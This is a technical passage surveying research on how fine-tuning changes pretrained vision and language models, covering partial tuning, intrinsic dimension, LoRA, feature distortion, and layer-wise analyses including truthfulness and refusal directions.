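Tuning four or six blocks gave nearly the same accuracy as tuning all 24. Tuning one block and freezing the rest came close to the 82.5% that the same network reached when trained on the labels from scratch.

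The half block, a small network with one hidden layer, is the most informative case because it processes each image patch separately and cannot collect new information from other patches. The 5.6-point gain from tuning it must therefore come from information that the frozen layers had already encoded in a form that no flat boundary could use, as in the earlier example of four tight clusters in the XOR layout. In Lowe and colleagues' tests on a large MAE, the attentive probe, which changes no pretrained weight, did about as well as tuning the half block.

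He et al. compared MAE with MoCo v3, which learns without labels by matching two views of each photograph. MoCo v3 had the higher linear probe accuracy, but MAE did better in every test that tuned part of the network, leading by 2.6 percentage points when four blocks were tuned. The ranking of two pretrained networks can therefore reverse when a test allows a little non-linear adjustment. They concluded that MAE's features are less linearly separable but stronger when a non-linear head is tuned on them.

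Changing the details of pretraining affected linear separability far more than final accuracy.

| Version of MAE | Linear probe | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an 8-block decoder | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Decoder of one block | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| Patches hidden in a regular grid | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Placeholders for hidden patches inside the main network | 59.6% | 84.2% |

Probe accuracy varies by 14 points, while accuracy after full fine-tuning varies by less than one. He and colleagues explain the decoder's effect by arguing that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels. With a one-block decoder, the last layers of the main network, whose output the probe uses, do some of the reconstruction, and fine-tuning can later adapt them to classification. Poor linear separability at the end of a network may therefore mean only that its last few layers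 were specialised for another task.

Pretraining can also supply some of the separability that labels would otherwise have to create. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners*, added a contrastive loss to MAE. In a vision transformer with 86 million weights, this raised accuracy by 5.9 points under a linear probe, by 2.5 points with one block tuned and by 1.1 points after full fine-tuning. The gain shrank as the labels could change more of the network. Fine-tuning was still faster, since the network needed only 55 passes through the labelled data to beat MAE's final fine-tuned accuracy.

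Huang and colleagues also measured distances on new images before fine-tuning. With the added loss, the average distance within a class was almost the same as in MAE (0.0377 against 0.0380), but the average distance between class centres was 10% larger (0.0340 against 0.0309). The loss therefore mainly separated the classes. Both networks were far from the tight clusters that long training with labels produces.

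### When labels are scarce

The MAE results depend on having about 1.28 million labelled photographs. In *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), Assran, Caron and colleagues tested MAE networks of three sizes with only a few labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| MAE network | What labels trained | 2 per class | 5 per class | About 13 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
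| Base | Output layer | 14.5% | 25.2% | 36.6% |
| Base | Output layer and last block | 25.0% | 40.5% | 51.1% |
| Large | Output layer | 22.1% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Large | Output layer and last block | 19.3% | 42.3% | 59.4% |
| Huge | Output layer | 18.6% | 32.8% | 46.7% |
| Huge | Output layer and last block | chance | chance | chance |

Tuning a block helped the base network at every label count and the large network when there were at least five images per class. In the huge network, it reduced accuracy to chance. A block of that network has about 20 million weights, while 13 images per class give only 13,000 examples. Assran and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, but this is probably only part of the explanation. An overfitted classifier usually does somewhat better than chance, so the training itself may have failed.

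Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) trains a network to give a partly hidden image the same representation as the full image, without reconstructing pixels as MAE does. With about 13 labels per class, a linear classifier on frozen features from a large MSN network reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the best MAE result, although the MSN network also used smaller image patches. With all the labels and full fine-tuning, base-size networks of the same design reached 83.4% with MSN and 83.6% with MAE. MAE's representations do contain non-linear class structure, but extracting it takes many more labels. How much a network must change to classify well is therefore a separate question from how many labels it needs to find that change.

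### A few hundred adjustable numbers

Freezing limits where a network can change. Another approach lets every weight change but only in a few coordinated ways. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models pretrained to fill in hidden words. They computed the fine-tuned weights as

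new weights = pretrained weights + Pz,

where z is a list of d adjustable numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads each of them over the whole network. Training changes only z, which also sets the weights of the new output layer. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%.

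A random projection can work because a large network has many good solutions. Suppose a network has three weights and the good solutions form a line in weight space. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss that line, but a random plane will almost certainly cross it, so two adjustable numbers are enough. If the good solutions form a plane, one number is enough. A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that the labels place few constraints on the weights, given their pretrained values.

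Aghajanyan and colleagues tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000 for each model. In a refined version, some of the d numbers set how strongly the update acts on each layer. The table gives the intrinsic dimension with this refinement for two tasks, MRPC and QQP, in which the model has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions.

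| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, but with layer scaling it needed 207 numbers on MRPC, which fit in less than a kilobyte. Without the scaling it needed 322, so some layers seem to matter more to the task than others.

These numbers are easy to overrate. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes is right about 67% of the time. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the target is 90% of that, or 81%, so training the 207 numbers gains about 14 points over always answering yes. Gaining the last few points may take far more numbers. A small count also doesn't limit how far the weights move, since changing one number in z can move all 355 million of them a long way. Intrinsic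 dimension measures how precisely the labels have to specify a change, which may have little to do with how far the hidden representations move.

Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily for all six, although pretraining used none of their labels. Easy tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, had a lower intrinsic dimension throughout than a set of deliberately difficult inference questions. Across many published models, intrinsic dimension also tended to be lower for larger models. That comparison mixes models pretrained in different ways, and the researchers lacked the resources to train one design at many sizes.

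### Deleting weights instead of changing them

Masking uses labels only to choose which pretrained weights to set to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a unit adds up one feature that identifies dogs and one that varies at random, deleting the weight on the random feature leaves a unit that detects dogs. A mask cannot strengthen a weak feature or reverse the sign of a weight, so it relies on connections already formed in pretraining. In 2020, Mengjie Zhao and colleagues learned such masks for BERT and RoBERTa and reached accuracy comparable to ordinary fine-tuning.

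Aghajanyan and colleagues connect masking to intrinsic dimension. They note that restricting their projection to zeros and ones turns the search for adjustable numbers into a search for weights to remove, and that earlier researchers had removed many of BERT's weights with little loss in performance. But a mask for RoBERTa-Large takes one bit per weight, or about 44 megabytes, so it can specify a change in far more detail than 207 numbers can. A successful mask is therefore good evidence that the pretrained network contains the right connections, but weak evidence that the task needs little information from the labels.

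### Low-rank updates

Random projections are awkward to train in very large models, so recent work uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two small matrices,

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, which has about a million weights, a rank of r = 2 leaves 4,096 numbers to train. Whatever the input, the update can change that matrix's output only along r directions. In a classifier this suits the push from a label loss, which has few directions when there are few classes.

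Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension in Gemma-3, a family of Google models. They trained the same model on the same school-level math word problems and varied only the text it learned to produce, which was either the answer alone or some form of reasoning followed by the answer. The intrinsic dimension was the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached a set training accuracy, the same for every form. The table shows some of the 14 forms for the model with 4 billion weights, with overall accuracy across six test sets.

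| What the model learned to write | Parameters needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 5,246 million | 7.2% |
| The answer after filler text | 2,730 million | 8.2% |
| A short explanation, then the answer | 3.9 million | 32.6% |
| The same with 2 irrelevant steps | 533 million | 26.3% |
| The same with 8 irrelevant steps | 1,969 million | 11.7% |
| An explanation of any length | 2.1 million | 42.0% |
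| A program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46.2% |

The largest value exceeds the model's size because a full-rank update uses two matrices for each matrix it changes. Across the 14 forms, the rank correlation between needing fewer parameters and answering more accurately was 0.93. Text length was a much weaker predictor, at 0.31.

The amount of change a task requires depends partly on how the training examples present it. Filler text had little effect, which suggests that the relevant content matters more than the extra length. However, the strong correlation may be partly due to the method, because the common threshold comes from the best-performing form. A form that the model learns poorly even when all its weights can change will need a very large update to reach that threshold. The estimates are also coarse, since the model needed more parameters with 4 irrelevant steps than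 with 8, although accuracy was higher with 4.

Like the partial tuning of MAE, *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (Zakarias and Tan, 2026) limits how much a pretrained vision network can change. It keeps MAE networks frozen and adds LoRA updates to two matrices in every block, with ranks from 1 to 128. It also tests an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which one set of LoRA updates keeps learning to reconstruct hidden patches, another learns the labels, and a penalty keeps the two sets close. Fine-tuning then starts from the reconstruction set, which the labels have influenced indirectly.

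On photographs of 200 bird species, the largest network reached about the same accuracy with rank 2 after this stage (about 330,000 trainable numbers) as with rank 128 without it (about 21 million). A rank-2 change was thus enough for that accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning did not find it. In general, experiments that restrict change give only an upper limit on how much change a task needs, and a better training method can lower that limit.

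### When an untrained output layer distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also change a network more than its task requires. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced much of the excess change to the new output layer. That layer usually starts with random weights, so its early errors cause training to change even excellent hidden features, but mainly for inputs like the training examples.

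A network with a single feature illustrates the problem. The correct output for an input (x1, x2) is x1 + x2, and pretraining has already produced this feature. The network multiplies it by an output weight v, which should ideally be 1. The only training example is (1, 0), with correct output 1. Because x2 is zero in this example, training leaves the feature's weight on x2 at 1. The weight on x1 and the output weight v change together, and with very small training steps the difference between their squares stays constant.

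| Starting value of v | Final v | Final weight on x1 | Output for the unseen input (0, 1), correct value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 1, learned first on the frozen feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the training example perfectly. In the first two, training spoiled a perfect feature because the output weight started out wrong, and the resulting error shows up only for an input outside the training data.

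Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with one linear hidden layer and squared error. They assume that the shifted test inputs vary in directions that are absent from the training data. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√(error on shifted inputs) ≥ √σ × [(cos θ/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε].

Here φ measures how wrong the output layer is at the start, and ε measures how wrong the pretrained features are. The number of features is k, w holds the correct weights from input to output, and σ is the smallest mean square of the shifted inputs along any direction. The angle θ is between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data.

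Features for directions missing from the training data never change, so the network can get those directions right only if its output layer comes close to the correct one. But an output layer that starts far from correct has to move a long way. Because the two layers are linked, the features for familiar inputs then also move a long way, which produces errors on those inputs. The network therefore gets some inputs wrong at every point in training, so stopping early does not help. Training only a linear probe on perfect features avoids these errors. If the features are poor, ε is large and the bound guarantees nothing.

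The remedy is to reduce φ by training the output layer first, on frozen features. This brings the layer close to a good solution, so fine-tuning the whole network afterwards has much less to correct. Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on networks pretrained without labels or on images with captions. The shifted images came from a different source than the training images but showed the same classes.

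| Test images | Output layer only | Whole network at once | Output layer first, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar sets, average | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Ten shifted sets, average | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 91.8% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| STL, shifted from CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| Satellite images of North America, familiar | 49.1% | 56.5% | 51.8% |
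| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, shifted | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning all layers at once was 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on familiar images and 7 points less accurate on shifted ones. Using accuracy on the shifted images to decide when to stop training, which a practitioner could not normally do, narrowed the gap to 61.3% for fine-tuning against 67.1% for the probe.

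They also measured how far the features moved, using 17 animal classes in which the shifted images show species not seen in training, such as brown bears after training on black bears. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the last-layer activations by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Training the output layer first cut these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009, and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.8% on familiar images and from 77.8% to 82.6% on shifted ones. About 94% of the movement was therefore unnecessary for these labels. However, the features of shifted images moved almost as much as those of familiar ones, which fits the theory less well, because features for unfamiliar directions do not move at all in the linear model.

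The satellite images are the main exception. Training the output layer first gave 51.8% accuracy on familiar satellite images, nearly 5 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for this task. If so, the features had to change a lot, and starting with a good output layer limited that change. Fine-tuning also beat the probe when the test images closely resembled the training images, and when the researchers replaced the pretrained network with an older, weaker one.

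With MAE, a probe on the base network did worse than tuning one block, even with only two labelled images per class. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier results in which probes beat fine-tuning only with very few examples, and fine-tuning won on all 11 data sets once there were more than 30 examples per class. Whether it helps to train the output layer alone first, and for how long, probably depends on how much of the class structure that layer can capture.

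Zakarias and Tan designed their extra stage partly to prevent this kind of damage. It improved average accuracy on all six of their image tasks, and on some of them the gain grew with the size of the network. On aircraft classification, the gain was 2.1 percentage points for the base network, 3.1 for the large one and 6.7 for the huge one (from 80.4% to 87.1%). These results support the idea that the starting point of fine-tuning matters even when most weights stay frozen. The experiments do not test the claim about shifted data, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

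## Language models before and after fine-tuning

Developers often publish both a base language model, trained only to predict text, and a version fine-tuned from it. Researchers can therefore compare the two layer by layer on the same inputs, without restricting what fine-tuning can change. During fine-tuning, models such as BERT usually learned to predict one label for each sentence or word. Newer models learn from example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Each next word of the answer is the correct label, and every other word in the model's vocabulary is a wrong one.

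### Change near the top of BERT

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned it on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it marks the answer to a question in a passage. In dependency parsing, it finds the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

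Researchers compared each layer before and after fine-tuning using representational similarity analysis (RSA) on 5,000 randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia. They also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. In a separate test, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest.

| Task | Where the layers begin to differ from base BERT | Top layers that must be free to change | Layers that suffice when the rest are cut off |
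|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly at the very top (still 0.84 at layer 11) | About 2 | 3 |
| SQuAD | After layer 7 | More than 3 | 5 |
| Dependency parsing | Layers 4 to 5 | More than for SQuAD | More than for SQuAD |

The last column shows that the bottom three layers can learn MNLI almost as well as the whole network, though they hardly changed when the whole network was fine-tuned. The task therefore does not have to be solved in the top layers, where most of the change happens. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the error signal weakens on its way down, so the layers closest to the loss change most.

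Their parsing results were less expected. Small non-linear probes on the frozen base model already identified grammatical relations between pairs of words with a score of 95.5 out of 100, yet fine-tuning for parsing changed more of the network than fine-tuning for the other tasks. They suggest that a parser has to assemble a whole tree, which takes several layers, while a probe only labels one relation at a time. A high probe score on the parts of a task may therefore be a poor guide to how much the network must change to do the whole task.

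Fine-tuning removed little of what BERT had learned. Across eight linguistic properties, from parts of speech to the roles of words in a sentence, probe scores fell by at most 2.9 points, compared with 6 to 41 points for a BERT with random weights. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD also changed the representations of texts from those collections much more than those of Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data.

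### Labels that were already separable

Because similarity scores do not measure how the classes change, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) groups each task's examples into clusters. Each cluster contains a single label, and the smallest convex shapes around the clusters do not overlap. If each label needs only one cluster, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. If a label needs many, its examples form separate groups scattered among examples of other labels.

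The table shows the last layer of the paper's smallest BERT, which has two layers of 128 units. The accuracies come from a probe with its own hidden layers, so it could learn curved boundaries.

| Task | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 653 | 46 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Functions of prepositions | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
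| Roles of prepositions | 46 | 46 | 58.4% | 60.3% |
| Types of question | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |

For parts of speech, fine-tuning with labels merged thousands of fragments into about one cluster per label, but the non-linear probe's score rose by less than one point. Most of the class information was therefore already in the last layer, and fine-tuning mainly changed its format. DiCarlo and Cox drew the same distinction between information and its format for vision. For question types, the probe's score rose by 16 points, so fine-tuning also brought more class information into the last layer.

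In the standard BERT, which has 768 units per layer, the labels were linearly separable before fine-tuning on every task except classifying question types. This is partly because the layers are wide. By the counting formula that Gherardi uses, a flat boundary has an even chance of separating about 1,540 randomly labelled points in 768 dimensions, but only about 260 in 128 dimensions.

Fine-tuning still pushed the labels further apart. Zhou and Srikumar call this surprising, because the labels were already separable and a classifier could have worked without moving them. The label loss explains most of this, because it keeps pushing classes apart after a boundary separates them. Zhou and Srikumar then tested whether the extra distance matters by fine-tuning the standard BERT on one task and measuring the labels for the 40 functions of prepositions, such as marking a place or a time.

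| Fine-tuned on | Labels now further from their nearest neighbour | Labels now closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Functions of prepositions | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Roles of prepositions | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

A part-of-speech tagger gives nearly all prepositions the same label, so fine-tuning a language model as a tagger moves their representations closer together and makes their different functions harder to distinguish. Training on one set of labels can therefore undo separation that pretraining had produced for another set. The tunnel layers of image classifiers similarly discard information that distinguishes classes absent from training.

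Fine-tuning preserved the overall layout of the labels better. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, and the two sets of distances correlated at more than 0.5 even in the top layers. Full neural collapse would have erased the layout by spacing all labels equally, so ordinary fine-tuning, here three passes through the data, stops well short of it.

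The new layout is partly specific to the training examples. In a four-layer BERT, the preposition task's label distances in the training and test sets had a correlation of 0.82 before fine-tuning and 0.44 after. Test accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%, the only reported case in which fine-tuning hurt performance.

### Word classes across depth

Classes become more separable with depth in image classifiers, but in language models this happens only for some inputs. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) measured manifold capacity in BERT for groups such as the 33 most common part-of-speech tags. When a placeholder hid the word, capacity rose from layer to layer, because the model has to work out the missing word from its neighbours. When the word was visible, capacity started high and fell with depth.

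The word "the" is always a determiner, so its identity reveals its class in the first layer. Capacity then falls as later layers mix in information about the surrounding words, which spreads out the copies of "the". For words that can take at least three different tags, class capacity instead rose with depth, most of all in the middle layers, because only the context determines which tag applies.

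Mamou and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on the part-of-speech labels. For visible words, this reversed the earlier trend, and capacity rose towards the last layer. It also rose for other groupings, such as names of people and places. For hidden words, fine-tuning had little effect on the part-of-speech classes, probably because the placeholder that replaces these words never appears during fine-tuning.

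In the pretrained model, a linear classifier trained on 80% of the visible words became more accurate with depth, while one trained on 10% became less accurate. Later layers made the classes less compact, and as with Luthra and colleagues' bound for images, a few examples are enough to train an accurate classifier only if the classes are compact.

### Where current models change, and where change helps

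The change is still greatest near the output in newer and much larger models. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose these families because developers had fine-tuned the models only on example answers, without a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

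In the largest model, centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and then dropped to about 0.94. The average activation vector moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the end.

These scores need some care because two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score about 0.80 on the 1,000 texts used here, according to Gröger and colleagues' formula for noise. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but Zhao and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. The jump in distance in the last layers also partly reflects scale, because activations there are much larger.

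Small changes in many layers also add up towards the top, so the weights provide a separate check on how much each layer changed. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights changed by about 0.05 in the early layers and by more than 0.10 in the last layer, roughly twice as much.

They then tested where change is most useful by dividing each model into five equal segments by depth and adding LoRA updates to only some of them, keeping the total number of trainable weights nearly constant. The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

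| Model | Accuracy with updates in all layers | Best placement, by depth | Accuracy with that placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 20–40% | 37.5% |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 20–80% | 30% |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 20–60% | 32% |

Updating only the bottom fifth of the layers gave 22% in the 13-billion model and 25% in the largest model. Updating only the top fifth of the smallest model gave 13.5%, while updating all its layers gave 19%. The layers that change most in unrestricted training are therefore not the ones where change helps most. Many later layers can build on a change in the middle, while a change in the last fifth can only alter how the model turns an almost finished computation into words.

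Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that new information overwrites old features in the top layers and combines with existing knowledge in the middle layers. Their evidence is weak. They swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models and tested both on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, which is only three more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

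The gains on GSM8K are larger, but they come from the best of several placements, and picking the best result tends to overstate the gain. The comparison also mixes two kinds of training, since the CKA scores measure the effect of the developers' broad training on example answers, while the placement results come from fresh training on math.

Tuning only the last block gave the MAE networks of He and colleagues most of the gain available from training with labels, but this was not true of language models doing math. One reason may be that classifying a photograph only requires reading out better what the network has already computed, while solving a word problem requires several steps of computation that later layers must continue.

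### Fine-tuning without labels

Change concentrated in the top layers would be a sign of labels only if training without labels did not produce it. González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) provide a label-free comparison in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*. They fine-tuned MPNet, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, using a contrastive loss with two passages from the same text in place of two views of a photograph. They trained it on 24,347 abstracts of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, without labels.

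The last layers again changed most, and the early ones barely changed. Fine-tuning only the last two layers gave almost the same result as fine-tuning all twelve. Change can therefore concentrate near the output even without labels.

The same study casts doubt on the idea that the error signal fails to reach the lower layers. When the researchers trained a network of the same kind from random weights, the quality of its representations rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so training can evidently reach the lower layers when they have something to learn. In a pretrained model, those layers probably change little because their features are already useful. However, the network with random weights trained for ten passes through the data instead of one, which gave its lower layers more time to change.

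Class structure also improved without labels. González-Márquez and colleagues predicted the topic of each abstract from its ten nearest neighbours in the last layer. Training without labels raised accuracy from 37.4% to 58.9%, compared with 63.3% for SBERT, a model trained on over a billion pairs of texts that people or websites had matched. Most of the gain came within the first 100 batches, about a minute of training. Training on Reddit posts still raised accuracy on the abstracts by 14.7 points, so the gain was not specific to the topic of the training text.

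Linear separability improved far less. A linear classifier gained only 2.7 points on average across seven other classification tasks, and almost nothing in two other pretrained models. Search for related texts, which depends on distances, improved by 20 points. Label-free fine-tuning had changed which texts were close together, but linear boundaries separated the classes about as well as before.

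### Similar activations, different features

Cosine similarity can make it look as if fine-tuning barely changes a model's activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer Google model, separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the comparison covers only the change from the additional training.

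The study also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary, which came from the starting model and stayed fixed, has 262,144 features for a layer of 1,152 units. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as program code or legal disclaimers. The table gives cosine similarities after 2,000 training examples, first for the raw activations and then for the features.

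| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |

Both numbers can be correct, because a raw cosine depends mostly on a vector's largest components. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) notes that a few coordinates with very large values dominate raw cosines in language models. For example, fine-tuning might leave unchanged a component that holds nine tenths of a vector's squared length, while the remaining tenth keeps its length but turns until its cosine with its old direction is 0.6. The cosine of the whole vector would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.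 The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before it computes the features, which can remove much of the constant part and leave the part that turned.

Thresholds add to the difference, because a feature in this dictionary is zero until its input passes a set level. If the level is 1 and fine-tuning lowers the input from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature drops from 1.05 to 0. Only a few features are active at a time, so several such small crossings can lower the cosine a lot.

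Whether the features or the raw vectors describe the change better depends on what the later layers use, and the study does not settle this. Chopra did not measure how much a random displacement of the same size would change the features, so it is unclear how much of the fall is specific to fine-tuning. A dictionary may also describe a changed model badly even if the model's behaviour has changed little. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues rebuilt the activations of a chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary from its base model. This preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat model. The same approach worked poorly on an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

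One of the study's conclusions is that training a model to refuse harmful requests, unlike the other tasks, alters mostly early layers. This rests on counts of 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method listed ten features for each direction of change it flagged as unusual, so the counts reflect three flagged directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosines for this task fall with depth, as they do for the other tasks.

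### Truth and refusal

A probe or a later layer may use only one direction of a representation, and an average over all directions can hide how that one changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks two such directions across three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and the final "instruct" version, which also went through the later training stages.

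The truthfulness direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". It was very similar in all three versions. A probe built from the base Llama model classified the instruct model's activations as true or false about as well as the instruct model's own probe, with differences of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six sets of statements. The base model's direction was also as effective as the instruct model's own at changing the instruct model's answers from "false" to "true" when added to its activations, and from "true" to "false" when subtracted.

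The refusal direction is a model's average representation of harmful requests minus its average representation of harmless ones. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions of the models fine-tuned from it. To test the direction's effect, Du and colleagues removed it while the instruct model answered harmful requests and added it while the model answered harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests that the instruct model refused.

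| Requests | No intervention | Its own direction | From the model tuned on example answers | From the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. Adding it to the intermediate model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not make the model answer harmful ones.

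Pretraining plausibly explains the difference. Telling true statements from false ones helps a model predict text, so the direction exists before fine-tuning begins. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so fine-tuning had to build most of the refusal behaviour. Similarly, in simulations by Thériault and colleagues, labels changed the hidden layer most when the classes were hardly distinct beforehand.

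Factual knowledge showed the same pattern as truthfulness. Du and colleagues copied activations from one run of a model into another to find which layers and words carry a fact. The resulting maps for the base and fine-tuned Llama models correlated at 0.98 or more. Copying activations from the base model into the fine-tuned models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The fine-tuned models could still use the base model's representations but had also developed new ones.

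### Why a rotated direction can leave a probe working

Tsatsos measured how far a direction in a model's representations turns during fine-tuning and whether a probe still works afterward. The test used four base models, each with its developer's instruction-trained version and a "distilled" version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1.

The probes separated 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones in XSTest, where the safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?". Each probe was trained on the base model's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and then applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. The angle measures how much fine-tuning rotates the direction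 from the average safe prompt's activations to the average unsafe prompt's.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled successor: angle, change in AUC | Instruction-trained successor: angle, change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
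| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

An activation can move any distance at right angles to a linear probe's weight vector without changing the probe's score.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the safe prompts form a round cloud centred on (0, 0) and the unsafe prompts form one centred on (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. Fine-tuning then moves the unsafe cloud straight up, so that its centre is at (2, 1.2). This turns the line between the centres by 31 degrees, but the old boundary still sorts every prompt as before because no prompt has moved horizontally.

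For clouds of this kind, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the centres along the probe's direction, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares several changes that all turn the line by 31 degrees.

| Change | AUC of the old probe | AUC of a probe trained on the successor |
|---|---|---|
| No change, for comparison | 0.921 | 0.921 |
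| The unsafe cloud moves up by 1.2 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| The same, with a vertical standard deviation of 3 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
| The gap turns without growing | 0.887 | 0.921 |

The angle alone doesn't distinguish these cases. In the last row, the old gap between the classes is multiplied by the cosine of the angle, so it shrinks and the probe gets worse. In the second row, fine-tuning has added a new difference between the classes and left the old one in place, so the old probe works as well as before and a new one could do better.

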